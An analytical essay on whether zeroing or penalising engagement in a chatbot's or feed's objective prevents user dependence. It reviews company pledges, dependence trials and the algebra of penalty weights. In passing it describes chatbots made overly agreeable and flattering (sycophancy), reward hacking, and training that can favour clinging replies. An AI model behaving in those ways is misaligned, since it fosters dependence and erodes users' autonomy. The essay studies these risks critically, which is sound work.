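# Can a zero or negative weight on engagement stop an AI system from making its users dependent?

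## The proposal and the argument behind it

An engagement measure tracks how much people use a product, for example by counting the minutes they spend, the messages they send, the links they click or the days they come back. Social media companies have for years set their feeds to raise these counts, and critics worry that chatbots built the same way will make people dependent. Dependence here means reliance that a person finds hard to reduce, or that erodes their ability or wish to manage without the system. One apparently simple remedy is for the company to remove engagement from the quantity its system maximises, or subtract it, and promise never to add it back.

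In August 2025, OpenAI made roughly this kind of promise about its chatbot ChatGPT. It wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for". It added that it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they found ChatGPT useful enough to come back to. It also hoped that people ChatGPT helps would subscribe.

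So the company set aside two engagement measures and kept a third, daily visits. There is a decent reason to keep it, since people return to useful things, such as a good dictionary. But they also return to things they can't leave alone, and a log of daily visits doesn't distinguish between the two. More visits also don't always mean more minutes. Someone who opens a chatbot thirty times a day for a minute each time spends half as long in it as someone who works in it for an hour, but may well be more dependent.

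OpenAI has since repeated the promise in different words. When it announced advertisements for some users in January 2026, it wrote in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Two months later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" changes the rule considerably, because enforcing it requires someone to judge which time did the user good, rather than only measure how much time the user spent.

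Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, starts from that judgement. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude's Constitution*, write that Claude should not try to foster excessive engagement or reliance where this is not in the person's genuine interest. They accept reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, whom people return to without feeling compelled.

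Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that New York's governor signed a law on 28 October 2026 prohibiting a dozen "unsafe" features when a companion chatbot talks with a child. According to the news site AlgeriaTech, one provision bars features that optimise engagement in ways that override the chatbot's safety guardrails. If that description is accurate, a developer may still reward engagement, provided that safety takes priority when the two conflict.

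### How a weighted sum steers a feed or a chatbot

The quantity that a company trains or sets a system to maximise is the system's objective. Feeds and chatbots commonly use a weighted sum, or something close to one:

R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wE·E

Each f is something the company can measure or predict, such as a user's rating of an answer or success at a task. Each w is the coefficient, or weight, by which the company multiplies the corresponding f. E is a measure of engagement, and wE is its weight. The remaining terms are everything in the sum except wE·E.

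When a feed is displayed, the software predicts how likely the user is to click each candidate post, like it or comment on it, and how long they will watch it. It multiplies each prediction by its weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe the core of a typical ranking algorithm this way in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which draws on a day-long workshop with people from industry and universities. They add that there are often hundreds of further terms and adjustments.

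Suppose a feed gives weight 1 to the chance that a user will like a post and weight 2 to the chance that the user would say in a survey that the post was worth their time. E is the number of minutes the software expects the user to spend on the post.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of "worth my time" | Expected minutes | Score if wE = 0.1 | Score if wE = 0 | Score if wE = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
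| Post A | 0.3 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Post B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

With a small positive weight on minutes, the long and mediocre post A ranks first. At zero, post B ranks above it, and a negative weight widens the gap. This is the intuition behind the proposal, and it works in this example. But the sum still includes the like, which platforms also count as engagement, and a rule about minutes doesn't change its weight.

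For a chatbot, the sum applies earlier, during training, because there is no stock of finished answers to sort. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT too eager to please, describes the steps. The company starts with a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it gives the model prompts, rates the responses against a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The signals include whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

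Some of the ratings typically come from a reward model, a second neural network. People choose the response they prefer from each pair they are shown, and developers train the network to predict those choices. It can then score far more responses than people could read.

OpenAI does not name time in the product among the signals in that account. The list is open-ended, so the omission is not conclusive, but OpenAI may already give minutes zero weight in ChatGPT, in which case adopting a zero weight would change little there.

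Another difference is that changing a feed's weights reorders posts that people have already written, while training a chatbot with new weights can give it conversational habits that nobody planned, including some that no designer thought to measure.

### The sign constraint

Written as a rule about the sum, the proposal is short:

wE ≤ 0

The rule restricts the sign of the weight on engagement, E, but not its size. The weight must be zero or negative, so −0.001 and −1,000 both satisfy the rule. At zero, E has no effect on the score. With a negative weight, engagement lowers the score, so if two responses do equally well on the other terms, the one that leads to less use scores higher.

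The case for such a rule rests partly on the effects of positive weights. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement makes people come back more. Several platforms kept some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods, and those users spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less, a difference that lasted months or years. The comparison is rough, because the ranking of ordinary feeds also included many terms other than engagement. If a positive weight increases use, one would naturally expect removing the weight to remove that increase.

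The rule is also easy to audit. An inspector with access to the objective can check whether the weight on engagement is zero or negative. Checking whether a chatbot behaves like a trusted friend would require reading many conversations, and inspectors could disagree about how to judge them.

The weights an inspector reads, however, are only one of several places where a company can pursue engagement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the goals of a whole company or team, a team's goals for six to twelve months, the measures that decide whether a new feature launches after a test of a week or two, and the weights inside the ranking function. The sign constraint governs only the weights. OpenAI's August 2025 statement concerned how the company measures success, which sounds more like a company goal, and "we do not optimize for time spent" could refer to any of the four. OpenAI still measures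 use, and *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) reported that its users turn to the chatbot more often, and for a wider variety of things, over time.

A statement that wE ≤ 0 is also incomplete unless it specifies what E counts. Cunningham and colleagues use "engagement" only for actions on a particular item, such as a click or a minute of watching, and call return visits "retention". By those definitions, a company could truthfully say that it had stopped rewarding engagement while it tuned everything to bring people back. Engagement and retention don't always move together. When YouTube switched in 2012 from maximising clicks to maximising a mixture of clicks and watch time, it reported that clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term.

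### Three claims the constraint might support

Suppose that a company adopts the constraint and keeps to it. An observer might take this to establish any of the following:

- (a) Nothing in the objective rewards engagement directly.
- (b) People use the system less than they would if engagement had a positive weight.
- (c) People's dependence on the system does not rise above its starting level.

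Anyone who can read the formula can check claim (a), at least for what E measures. Claim (b) compares two versions of a product, so a company could test it by giving one group of users a system with a positive weight and a similar group a system without one, then comparing how much each group uses its system.

Claim (c) is about people over time, and it is much harder to check. Checking it requires measuring dependence itself more than once and choosing a baseline. For a new user, the obvious baseline is the day before they first used the chatbot. Someone who has relied on a chatbot for two years may already be highly dependent, and a rule that only kept their dependence at that level would do them little good.

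Claim (b) can be true when claim (c) is false, though it is easy to infer (c) from (b). In an invented example, a group of people start out using a chatbot for 10 minutes a day. Within a year, their use would climb to 60 minutes a day with a positive weight on minutes, and to 40 with a zero weight. Claim (b) is true by a wide margin. But use has still quadrupled with the zero weight, and if dependence has grown along with it, claim (c) is false.

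Only (c) is the protection the proposal is supposed to deliver. A parent who hears that a company does not optimise for time spent wants to know whether their child will be able to stop using the product, and has no particular interest in the company's formula.

### What has to be true for the constraint to protect anyone

Inferring claim (c) from wE ≤ 0 requires at least six further premises. Each could be false while the other five are true, so each needs its own test. The sections below discuss them in order.

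1. Engagement tracks dependence. The constraint acts on E, a proxy: a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure. Holding E down protects people only if dependence stays down with it. There is some support for this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which indicators of emotional dependence go together with heavy use. OpenAI leaned on the same link in October 2026, when it met concern about teenagers with the figures that Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reported: an average of under 15 minutes a day, with fewer than 2% of teenagers using the chatbot for more than three hours at a stretch. Those numbers reassure only a reader who already thinks that short use means little dependence.

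2. The remaining terms do not reward dependence. A system can get high user ratings by being correct, and perhaps also by being warm, flattering and always available. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on people who turn to chatbots for mental health support, calls attachment a predictable consequence of systems that developers optimise for warmth, responsiveness and continued engagement. Setting wE to zero deals with continued engagement and leaves warmth and responsiveness in the sum. Eight US states make a similar connection in lawsuits that they filed in October 2026. As Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) relates, they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, which encouraged users to trust it and spend more time with it. That is an allegation and not a finding, but the route it describes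 needs no term for minutes.

3. The penalty is large enough. This premise matters to the extent that the remaining terms do reward dependence. If a clinging style of conversation earns higher ratings, the penalty on the extra use must cost the system at least as much as the ratings bring in. A weight of exactly zero imposes no cost at all, so a company that chooses zero has to rely on its remaining terms being harmless.

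4. The system cannot substitute. Substitution is a shift from a penalised behaviour to an unpenalised one that earns similar reward. If E counts minutes per session, training might favour a chatbot that keeps each session short and gives people reasons to open another. The measured quantity would fall, as intended, and the person might be no freer than before.

5. Dependence brings no later reward. Suppose that people who have come to lean on a chatbot rate its answers more generously the following month. A training process that adds up reward across many conversations would then favour whatever made them lean on it, even though no term in the objective mentions dependence. This would be an instrumental incentive, a reason to bring something about because it raises reward later. How strong it can be depends on how far ahead the training process counts. A process that scores each response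 by itself, and ignores everything afterwards, leaves much less room for it.

6. Nobody selects models for engagement afterwards. A company that trains ten models with wE = 0 and releases the one that people use most has rewarded engagement after all, through its own choice. The possibility is a live one, because the small trials that OpenAI described running before a release looked at usage patterns as well as at ratings and side-by-side preferences. A measure by which a company decides whether to release a model, or a change to a feed, is a launch metric, and a constraint on the training objective does not touch it.

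## Does engagement measure dependence?

The first premise is that engagement tracks dependence. Whether it does depends partly on the kind of dependence, because researchers use the word for several conditions that can occur separately and need quite different measurements.

### Kinds of dependence and how researchers measure them

Heavy use is a lot of use, which a company can measure from its logs. A habit forms through repetition, until a cue triggers the use with little thought, as when someone opens a chatbot every time they sit down on a train. Neither is dependence in itself, because people can often stop a heavy or habitual activity without much trouble.

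*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured emotional dependence by questionnaire in a trial of ChatGPT users. The questionnaire used a scale from 1 to 5 to measure how distressed people feel when they are away from the chatbot and how much they feel they need it. A separate scale measured problematic use, meaning excessive and compulsive use that damages a person's health or social life. Turning to a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically a disorder. According to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026), psychologists call use problematic when someone loses control over the habit, lets it crowd out the rest of their life or carries on despite real harm.

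Other kinds of dependence concern judgement and skill. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as accepting a wrong answer or delegating something one should not delegate. Researchers often measure reliance by asking people a question, showing them the AI's answer and letting them answer again. They can then count how often people switch to the AI's answer, or measure how far they move towards it. Someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI suggest 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway.

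Ibrahim and colleagues separate these single lapses from overdependence, a pattern in which a person replaces their own judgement and learning with the machine's. Both can lead to loss of skill. The natural way to test for that loss is to give people a task without the chatbot, before and after some months of use, and compare them with a group who never had it. Ibrahim and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence so far of harm from overreliance, which they attribute partly to a lack of valid measures.

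The questionnaires also have problems. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, researchers have mostly adapted their scales of "AI dependence" from scales for social media or smartphone addiction, or written new ones, some of which may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. If a questionnaire asks whether people would struggle to do their work without the chatbot, some will agree because they feel lost without it, and others because it is a good tool, just as most accountants would struggle without spreadsheets. Definitions can also treat different problems as one. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a definition of generative AI addiction that combines excessive attachment with difficulty in stopping, although a person may have one without the other.

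Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching what people do when they lose something they rely on. Product updates occasionally create these conditions unintentionally. In February 2023 the companion app Replika abruptly removed erotic roleplay, and in August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users found colder than its predecessor. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% in the Replika forum and 15% in the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

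People who post in these forums are probably more enthusiastic than the average user, and a post isn't enough to diagnose dependence. But most of them could still spend as many minutes with the product after the updates as before. They were grieving the loss of a personality, which a count of minutes doesn't measure.

### Four people and their logs

A translator spends six hours a day with a chatbot, checking terms and comparing drafts. She could do the job without the chatbot, though more slowly, and she doesn't think about it at weekends. She is among the company's heaviest users by any count, but she is not dependent. A penalty on minutes would push the system to give her less of something she values.

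A person can depend on a chatbot without spending much time on it. A man could send it one short message before every decision: whether to answer his sister, whether to take the earlier train, whether to apologise for a remark at lunch. Ten such messages would take him about four minutes a day, far below the average of just under 15 minutes that OpenAI offered as reassurance about teenagers, even if he could no longer make up his mind alone. The share of his decisions that he takes to the chatbot would reveal his dependence, but the company can't calculate it because its logs don't include the decisions people make on their own.

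Changes in use are no easier to interpret. Suppose two students each use a chatbot for help with statistics for 40 minutes a day in autumn, but only five minutes a day by spring. One has learned statistics, while the other has given up on it and is on course to fail. An hour-long exam without the chatbot would show the difference, but their usage logs look the same. A company that took falling use as proof of growing independence would count both students as successes.

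These people are invented, so they show that how much someone uses an AI system can differ from how much they depend on it, but not how often this happens. Research on older people who use chatbots for company also suggests that the two can differ. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance, or a central role in how someone manages their emotions.

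### Two selves in one session

Even for a single person, more use can be a good sign or a bad one. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains why with a model of someone scrolling through a feed. The model treats the person as two decision-makers, an impulsive self that reacts only to the item on the screen and a deliberate self that looks ahead and considers whether staying is worthwhile. It defines what the person really wants by the deliberate self's preferences.

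Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, in which case the person goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The deliberate self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and it remains interested after each item with probability q. With every item, the person also gives up W, the value of whatever they would otherwise be doing. Once the deliberate self loses interest, it gains nothing more, but the person keeps giving up W per item until one doesn't appeal to the impulsive self.

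The expected number of items in a session, T, and the expected net value of the session to the deliberate self, S, are then:

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first part covers the items the person wanted and the second part covers the overrun. The deliberate self can foresee the overrun, so if S would be negative, the person doesn't open the feed.

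Take W = 1 and v = 2, and suppose that the platform can change its content in either of two ways:

| Content | q | p | Items per session (T) | Net value (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes lengthen the session from five items to eight. One raises its value to the user from 5 to 8, and the other cuts it to 2. A platform that measures only session length can't tell which has happened. If it keeps making the content harder to put down, sessions grow until p reaches 5/6, where the user views ten items and gets a net value of zero. Beyond that point, the user quits altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and it would puzzle the platform's operators because engagement had risen steadily until then.

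The argument also applies to shorter sessions, which matters more for a penalty. When a session shrinks from eight items to five, the person may have avoided three items they would have regretted or missed three they would have enjoyed. So the model gives no general reason to prefer either less use or more. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants its users to be happy. The platform's mistake is to infer what people want from what they do, and a company that treats every minute of use as harm makes a similar mistake in the opposite direction.

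The model explains regretted time better than it explains dependence. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that in formal models of addiction, past consumption also changes what a person will want later, which it does not do in theirs. The model also fits a feed better than a chatbot, because a feed can supply the next item unasked, while a chatbot's user normally has to write something to continue the conversation.

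### What the chatbot trials found

Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a version of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice, or an engaging voice with more expressive replies) and a kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). People used it for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, with a range from about one minute to nearly 28.

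Participants who spent more time ended the trial more emotionally dependent (regression coefficient 0.10) and with more problematic use (0.04). They were also lonelier and socialised less. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's earlier scores, and all four results had p-values below 0.0001. The link between time and dependence supports the premise.

The p-value doesn't show how strong the tendency was. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a link, and in a large sample even a weak link can have one. With 981 people, a correlation of about 0.13 gives a p-value below 0.0001 but accounts for less than 2% of the differences between people. The link in the trial may well be stronger than this minimum. A person's earlier dependence score was a much better guide to their final score. Each extra point near the start went with about three-quarters of a point at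 the end.

However, that earlier score was not a true baseline. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, notes that the researchers first recorded dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week. Many participants had also used ChatGPT before the trial, and the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot. So it can't show whether dependence rose above its level before people began using chatbots, which is what claim (c) is about.

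The link between minutes and dependence also varied with the product and the topic. People spent longest with the engaging voice, at 6.16 minutes a day compared with 4.35 for text. Yet when Fang and colleagues compared people with equal daily time, those with the engaging voice were less dependent than those with text, by 0.11 points. This advantage faded among people who talked for longer each day. Dependence rose more steeply with time in impersonal conversations than in open-ended ones. The comparison at equal time is less clean than a purely random one, because the version of the chatbot affected how long people talked. Still, if a minute of one kind of conversation goes with more dependence than a minute of another, a single penalty per minute will be too harsh on some uses and too lenient on others.

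Counting messages instead of minutes would not help much. Fang and colleagues chose minutes because people exchange messages at different rates in text and in speech. For example, someone may type several questions in one message but ask them one at a time when talking.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the effects of a chatbot's style from the effects of how much people use it. They recruited 2,026 British adults for conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, so everyone had roughly the same schedule. The researchers varied how far the model sought a relationship with the user by means of a steering vector, a pattern that they added to or subtracted from the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more personal or colder and more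 formal.

On a 100-point scale, people who used relationship-seeking models scored about 6 points higher on separation distress, meaning how sad they felt when each week's conversations ended, than people who used relationship-avoiding ones. They also scored almost 6 points higher on wanting to seek AI companionship in future. The chatbot's style changed these signs of attachment while the schedule of use stayed the same, so a weight on minutes, whatever its sign, would have done very little to favour one style over the other.

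Kirk and colleagues also found that people can come to want an AI more while liking it less. After the first conversation, participants rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Separation distress rose in every group, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking models. The researchers classed 23.4% of participants as showing this pattern of rising wanting and falling liking, which they treat as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimate that for every 20 people who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person will show the pattern. The estimate is one more for every 12 people when the relationship-seeking model discusses emotional topics and the relationship-avoiding one discusses politics.

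To check the questionnaire answers, the researchers ended the study by letting participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. About 44% did, compared with 28% in a separate study of 1,506 people who had talked to their AI only once. Those who said goodbye had also reported much more separation distress. But goodbyes were also common with the coldest model, perhaps because people were curious about how it would respond, so even behaviour needs some interpretation.

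These signs don't establish dependence in the full sense. Someone can be sad when a study ends and still be able to stop, and the fixed schedule left participants little chance to show compulsive use. The relationship-seeking models also did not measurably improve or worsen people's emotional or social health over the month.

### Whether cutting use would cut dependence

A correlation is not enough for the sign constraint to protect anyone through this first premise. Using the chatbot less has to make people less dependent, or stop them from becoming dependent. Neither trial tests this, because neither randomised how long people talked. Kirk and colleagues compared a month of conversations with a single one, but the two came from separate studies, and people were not assigned to them at random. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, the heavier users chose to use the chatbot more, and a person who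 already feels that they need it will naturally spend more time with it. To the extent that dependence causes heavier use, a company that cuts use does not address the dependence itself.

Most other studies leave the same question open. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 404 people in which longer sessions were associated with more problematic use, and problematic use with loneliness. The survey measured everything at one time, so it can't establish which came first. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for a year. The results suggest that loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots, and that doing so may then make them lonelier.

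Experiments on social media come closer to testing the effect of using it less. Kleinberg and colleagues cite two, by Tromholt (2016) and by Allcott and colleagues (2022), as evidence that people whom researchers induce to stay off social media appear no less happy, and that some appear happier. This suggests that much of the use is worth little to the user. But happiness is not the same as dependence, and stopping for the length of an experiment is easier than stopping permanently.

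Measuring how much people use an AI companion can miss large differences in how they are doing. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study that Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026. They surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, and 244 of them donated their chats. Overall, more intense use appeared to go with higher well-being, but the pattern varied among users. Intense users who felt proud of their use or found it meaningful were doing well, while those with few friends and relatives to confide in were doing badly, especially if they had come for companionship.

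SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026), a blog essay about the paper, reports a coefficient of −0.48 between companionship use and well-being. It also says the researchers' intensity score combined time spent, emotional attachment and the chatbot's place in a person's routine. If so, we can't tell from the results what time alone predicts, because the score already includes some of the attachment that time is supposed to predict.

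The same study gives a reason to distrust what people say about their own use. Just under 12% of participants named companionship as their main motive, but slightly over half described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and more than 80% of the donated conversations were mainly about emotional or social support.

Some psychologists doubt that people's bonds with chatbots amount to attachment or addiction. Dolan reports on a 2026 review in Addictive Behaviors Reports by Impram, Szabo and colleagues, who examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. They found that the studies did not demonstrate either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Under their strict definition, a person attached to a chatbot wants to stay close to it, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when they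 are apart. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, similarly question whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept.

These objections mainly concern the evidence and the labels, and they don't rule out substantial harm. The man who can't choose a train without asking would probably not meet the criteria for an addiction, but he has still lost some independence. The evidence is also limited. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, reviewed 51 papers on reliance, attachment and dependence, of which only 22 reported original data. Yan judged the evidence to be weaker in 16 of those and moderate in six.

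On current evidence, minutes of use predict emotional dependence to some extent across a group of users, but nobody has established that they identify which individuals are dependent. They may be a better indicator at the extremes, since it is hard to talk to a chatbot for hours every day without giving something up. Even there, they would wrongly flag the translator, and the MIT and OpenAI trial provides little evidence about such heavy use because its heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. There is even less evidence on whether minutes predict loss of skill, because logs don't record how well a person manages without the chatbot.

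## What the sign of a coefficient guarantees

Suppose minutes of use track dependence closely enough to be worth controlling. The sign constraint then provides one guarantee, which has a short proof. Lowering the weight on engagement never raises engagement, as long as nothing else in the objective changes and the system finds the highest-scoring option available.

### Why a lower weight never means more use

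Let F be the sum of the remaining terms, so that the system maximises F + wE·E. For a feed, the options are possible orderings of posts. For a chatbot in training, they are the finished models that training could produce. Take two weights, a and b, with b the lower. Option A scores highest under weight a, and option B scores highest under weight b. Because A wins under a,

F(A) + a·E(A) ≥ F(B) + a·E(B)

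and because B wins under b,

F(B) + b·E(B) ≥ F(A) + b·E(A)

Adding the two inequalities cancels every F and leaves

(a − b)·(E(A) − E(B)) ≥ 0

Since a − b is positive, E(A) can't be smaller than E(B). The lower weight leads to the same engagement or less.

This is a standard argument. *Penalty Methods* (Venkatraman and Lakshmanan, 2013), a set of lecture notes on optimisation, uses it to show that a larger penalty for breaking a constraint never leads to a worse violation. *Profit Maximization* (Border, 2020) uses a closely related argument to show that a higher tax on each unit a firm produces never raises its output. A negative weight is in effect a tax on engagement. The proof works for any number of remaining terms, even if nobody knows what they reward.

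Border points out that a firm maximising revenue and a firm maximising profit both cut output when the tax rises, so an economist can't tell from the cut which kind of firm it is. Likewise, if a company lowers the weight on minutes and minutes fall, this is no evidence that the remaining terms reward good advice, because minutes would also have fallen if those terms rewarded flattery.

By the same inequalities, the rest of the objective, F, never improves as the penalty grows and may get worse, as Venkatraman and Lakshmanan prove. A positive weight also lowers F, in exchange for more engagement, so F is highest when the weight is zero. A company that chooses zero therefore pursues its remaining terms as fully as possible, which is good if they measure help but bad if they measure how much people enjoy flattery.

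### What the proof leaves out

The proof is about E and doesn't cover dependence. In a hypothetical example, a company can release either a chatbot that entertains people with quizzes and long stories or one that encourages them to consult it briefly before each decision.

| | Remaining terms | Minutes a day | Dependence (0 to 10) | Score if wE = 0.1 | Score if wE = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storyteller | 6 | 60 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
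| Adviser | 8 | 30 | 5 | 11 | 8 |

Cutting the weight from 0.1 to zero replaces the storyteller with the adviser. Minutes halve, as the proof requires, but dependence rises from 3 to 5. A negative weight wouldn't restore the storyteller, because the adviser does better on both quantities in the objective.

The proof also compares two finished systems with each other, but it doesn't compare either one with where people started. This is the same gap between claims (b) and (c), and algebra about the weight can't close it.

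A further gap comes from the word "highest". Training doesn't inspect every possible model and pick the best. It begins with one model and improves it in small steps, and it can end with a model that beats its close neighbours but not some very different alternative. If each training run falls short of the best achievable score by at most ε, adding the inequalities gives a weaker result:

E(B) ≤ E(A) + 2ε/(a − b)

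A very small cut in the weight on minutes gives almost no guarantee against a rise in use. Suppose that each run gets within 0.05 points of the best score. If the company lowers the weight from 0.1 to zero, use can rise by at most one minute, but if it lowers the weight from 0.01 to zero, use can rise by as much as ten.

Such shortfalls probably occur. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy gradient, the usual family of methods for training language models by reinforcement learning. They prove that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time around mediocre outputs if the starting model produces them more often than the best ones. Two runs with different weights could therefore end with very different results because one got stuck. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on reward hacking, similarly notes that the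 behaviour an algorithm finds depends on its search procedure and budget.

Finally, companies rarely change only one weight. When a team removes a term from a ranking formula, it will usually retune the rest so that the feed still performs well. The general result for that case is the law of supply from economics. *Cost Minimization (among other things)*, another set of lecture notes, gives it for a firm facing new prices. Applied to an objective, the law means that if you multiply the change in each weight by the change in the quantity it weights, the sum of the products is never negative, although individual products can be.

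For example, suppose a feed scores survey answers, likes and minutes, and has two possible orderings of posts:

| | Survey score | Likes | Minutes | Score with weights 1, 1 and 0.1 | Score with weights 1, 3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering P | 5 | 2 | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Ordering Q | 1 | 4 | 30 | 8 | 13 |

In one update, the company stops rewarding minutes and triples the weight on likes. The feed switches from P to Q, and minutes rise from 20 to 30. An inspector who checked only the weight on minutes would approve the change.

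The comparison also shows why a weight means little on its own. Doubling every weight in a formula doesn't change the ranking, so "minus 0.1 per minute" could be a harsh penalty or a trivial one, depending on the other terms in the formula.

### Which way training pushes dependence

A more direct approach is to ask how training changes dependence itself. Let D be the dependence that a model would produce in its users, for instance their average score on a questionnaire after three months. D has a definite value that varies with the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, though nobody can find that value by inspecting the model.

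The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, lists how fast that quantity would change with each parameter. Gradient ascent moves the parameters in the direction that raises the objective fastest, which is Σ wi∇fi + wE∇E. By the chain rule, dependence then changes at the rate

Σ wi(∇D·∇fi) + wE(∇D·∇E)

The dot in ∇D·∇E means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sum is positive if adjusting the model to raise engagement would also raise dependence, negative if it would lower dependence, and zero if the two are unrelated at that point.

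Write P for the first part, the push that the remaining terms give to dependence, and g for ∇D·∇E. Dependence stops rising when P + wE·g is zero or less. Whether a zero or negative weight achieves this depends on the signs of both P and g:

| Push from the remaining terms (P) | Link between engagement and dependence (g) | Zero or negative weights that stop dependence rising |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or negative | Zero or positive | All of them |
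| Positive | Positive | Only −P/g and below |
| Positive | Zero or negative | None |
| Zero or negative | Negative | Only those from −P/g up to zero |

The sign is enough only in the first row. In the second row, the size of the weight also matters. If P is 0.6 and g is 0.2, the company needs a weight of −3 or below to stop dependence from rising. A weight of −1 satisfies the sign constraint, but dependence still rises at two-thirds of its former speed.

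In the last two rows, if g is negative, a penalty on engagement increases dependence. This is plausible because a chatbot usually takes longer to teach a student to solve a problem than to hand over the solution. If the easiest way for training to reduce minutes is to replace explanations with answers, a penalty on minutes will produce students who finish sooner but are less able to manage alone.

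Shang and colleagues describe one way a positive P could arise even if nobody intends to reward dependence. In their simplified model of a chatbot, each possible output has a list of features, and training changes an output's score based on its own reward and the rewards on outputs with similar features. Each output's contribution to that change is its current probability, times its advantage (its reward minus the current average), times its similarity to the output whose score is changing.

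Suppose a chatbot gives a warm and useful answer 30% of the time, with an advantage of 0.5, and a warm and clinging answer 5% of the time, with an advantage of −0.4. The two answers have a similarity of 0.8, each has a similarity of 1 with itself, and all other answers are unrelated to the clinging one. The clinging answer's own reward lowers its score by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, while the useful answer's reward raises it by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. The clinging answer becomes more likely even though its own reward is below average, because training has in effect rewarded warmth.

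Shang and colleagues expect an answer with a below-average reward to generally become less likely, as long as similar answers earn similar rewards. The example doesn't meet that condition, and real chatbots might not either if their most helpful and most clinging answers sound alike. Shang and colleagues analyze a single prompt and a model much simpler than a neural network, so their analysis shows how the spillover can happen but not how large it is in practice.

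They also prove that a mistaken reward on an output has little effect if the starting model hardly ever produces that output. So the same negative weight might greatly change a model that already encourages users to depend on it, but have almost no effect, at least at first, on one that rarely does.

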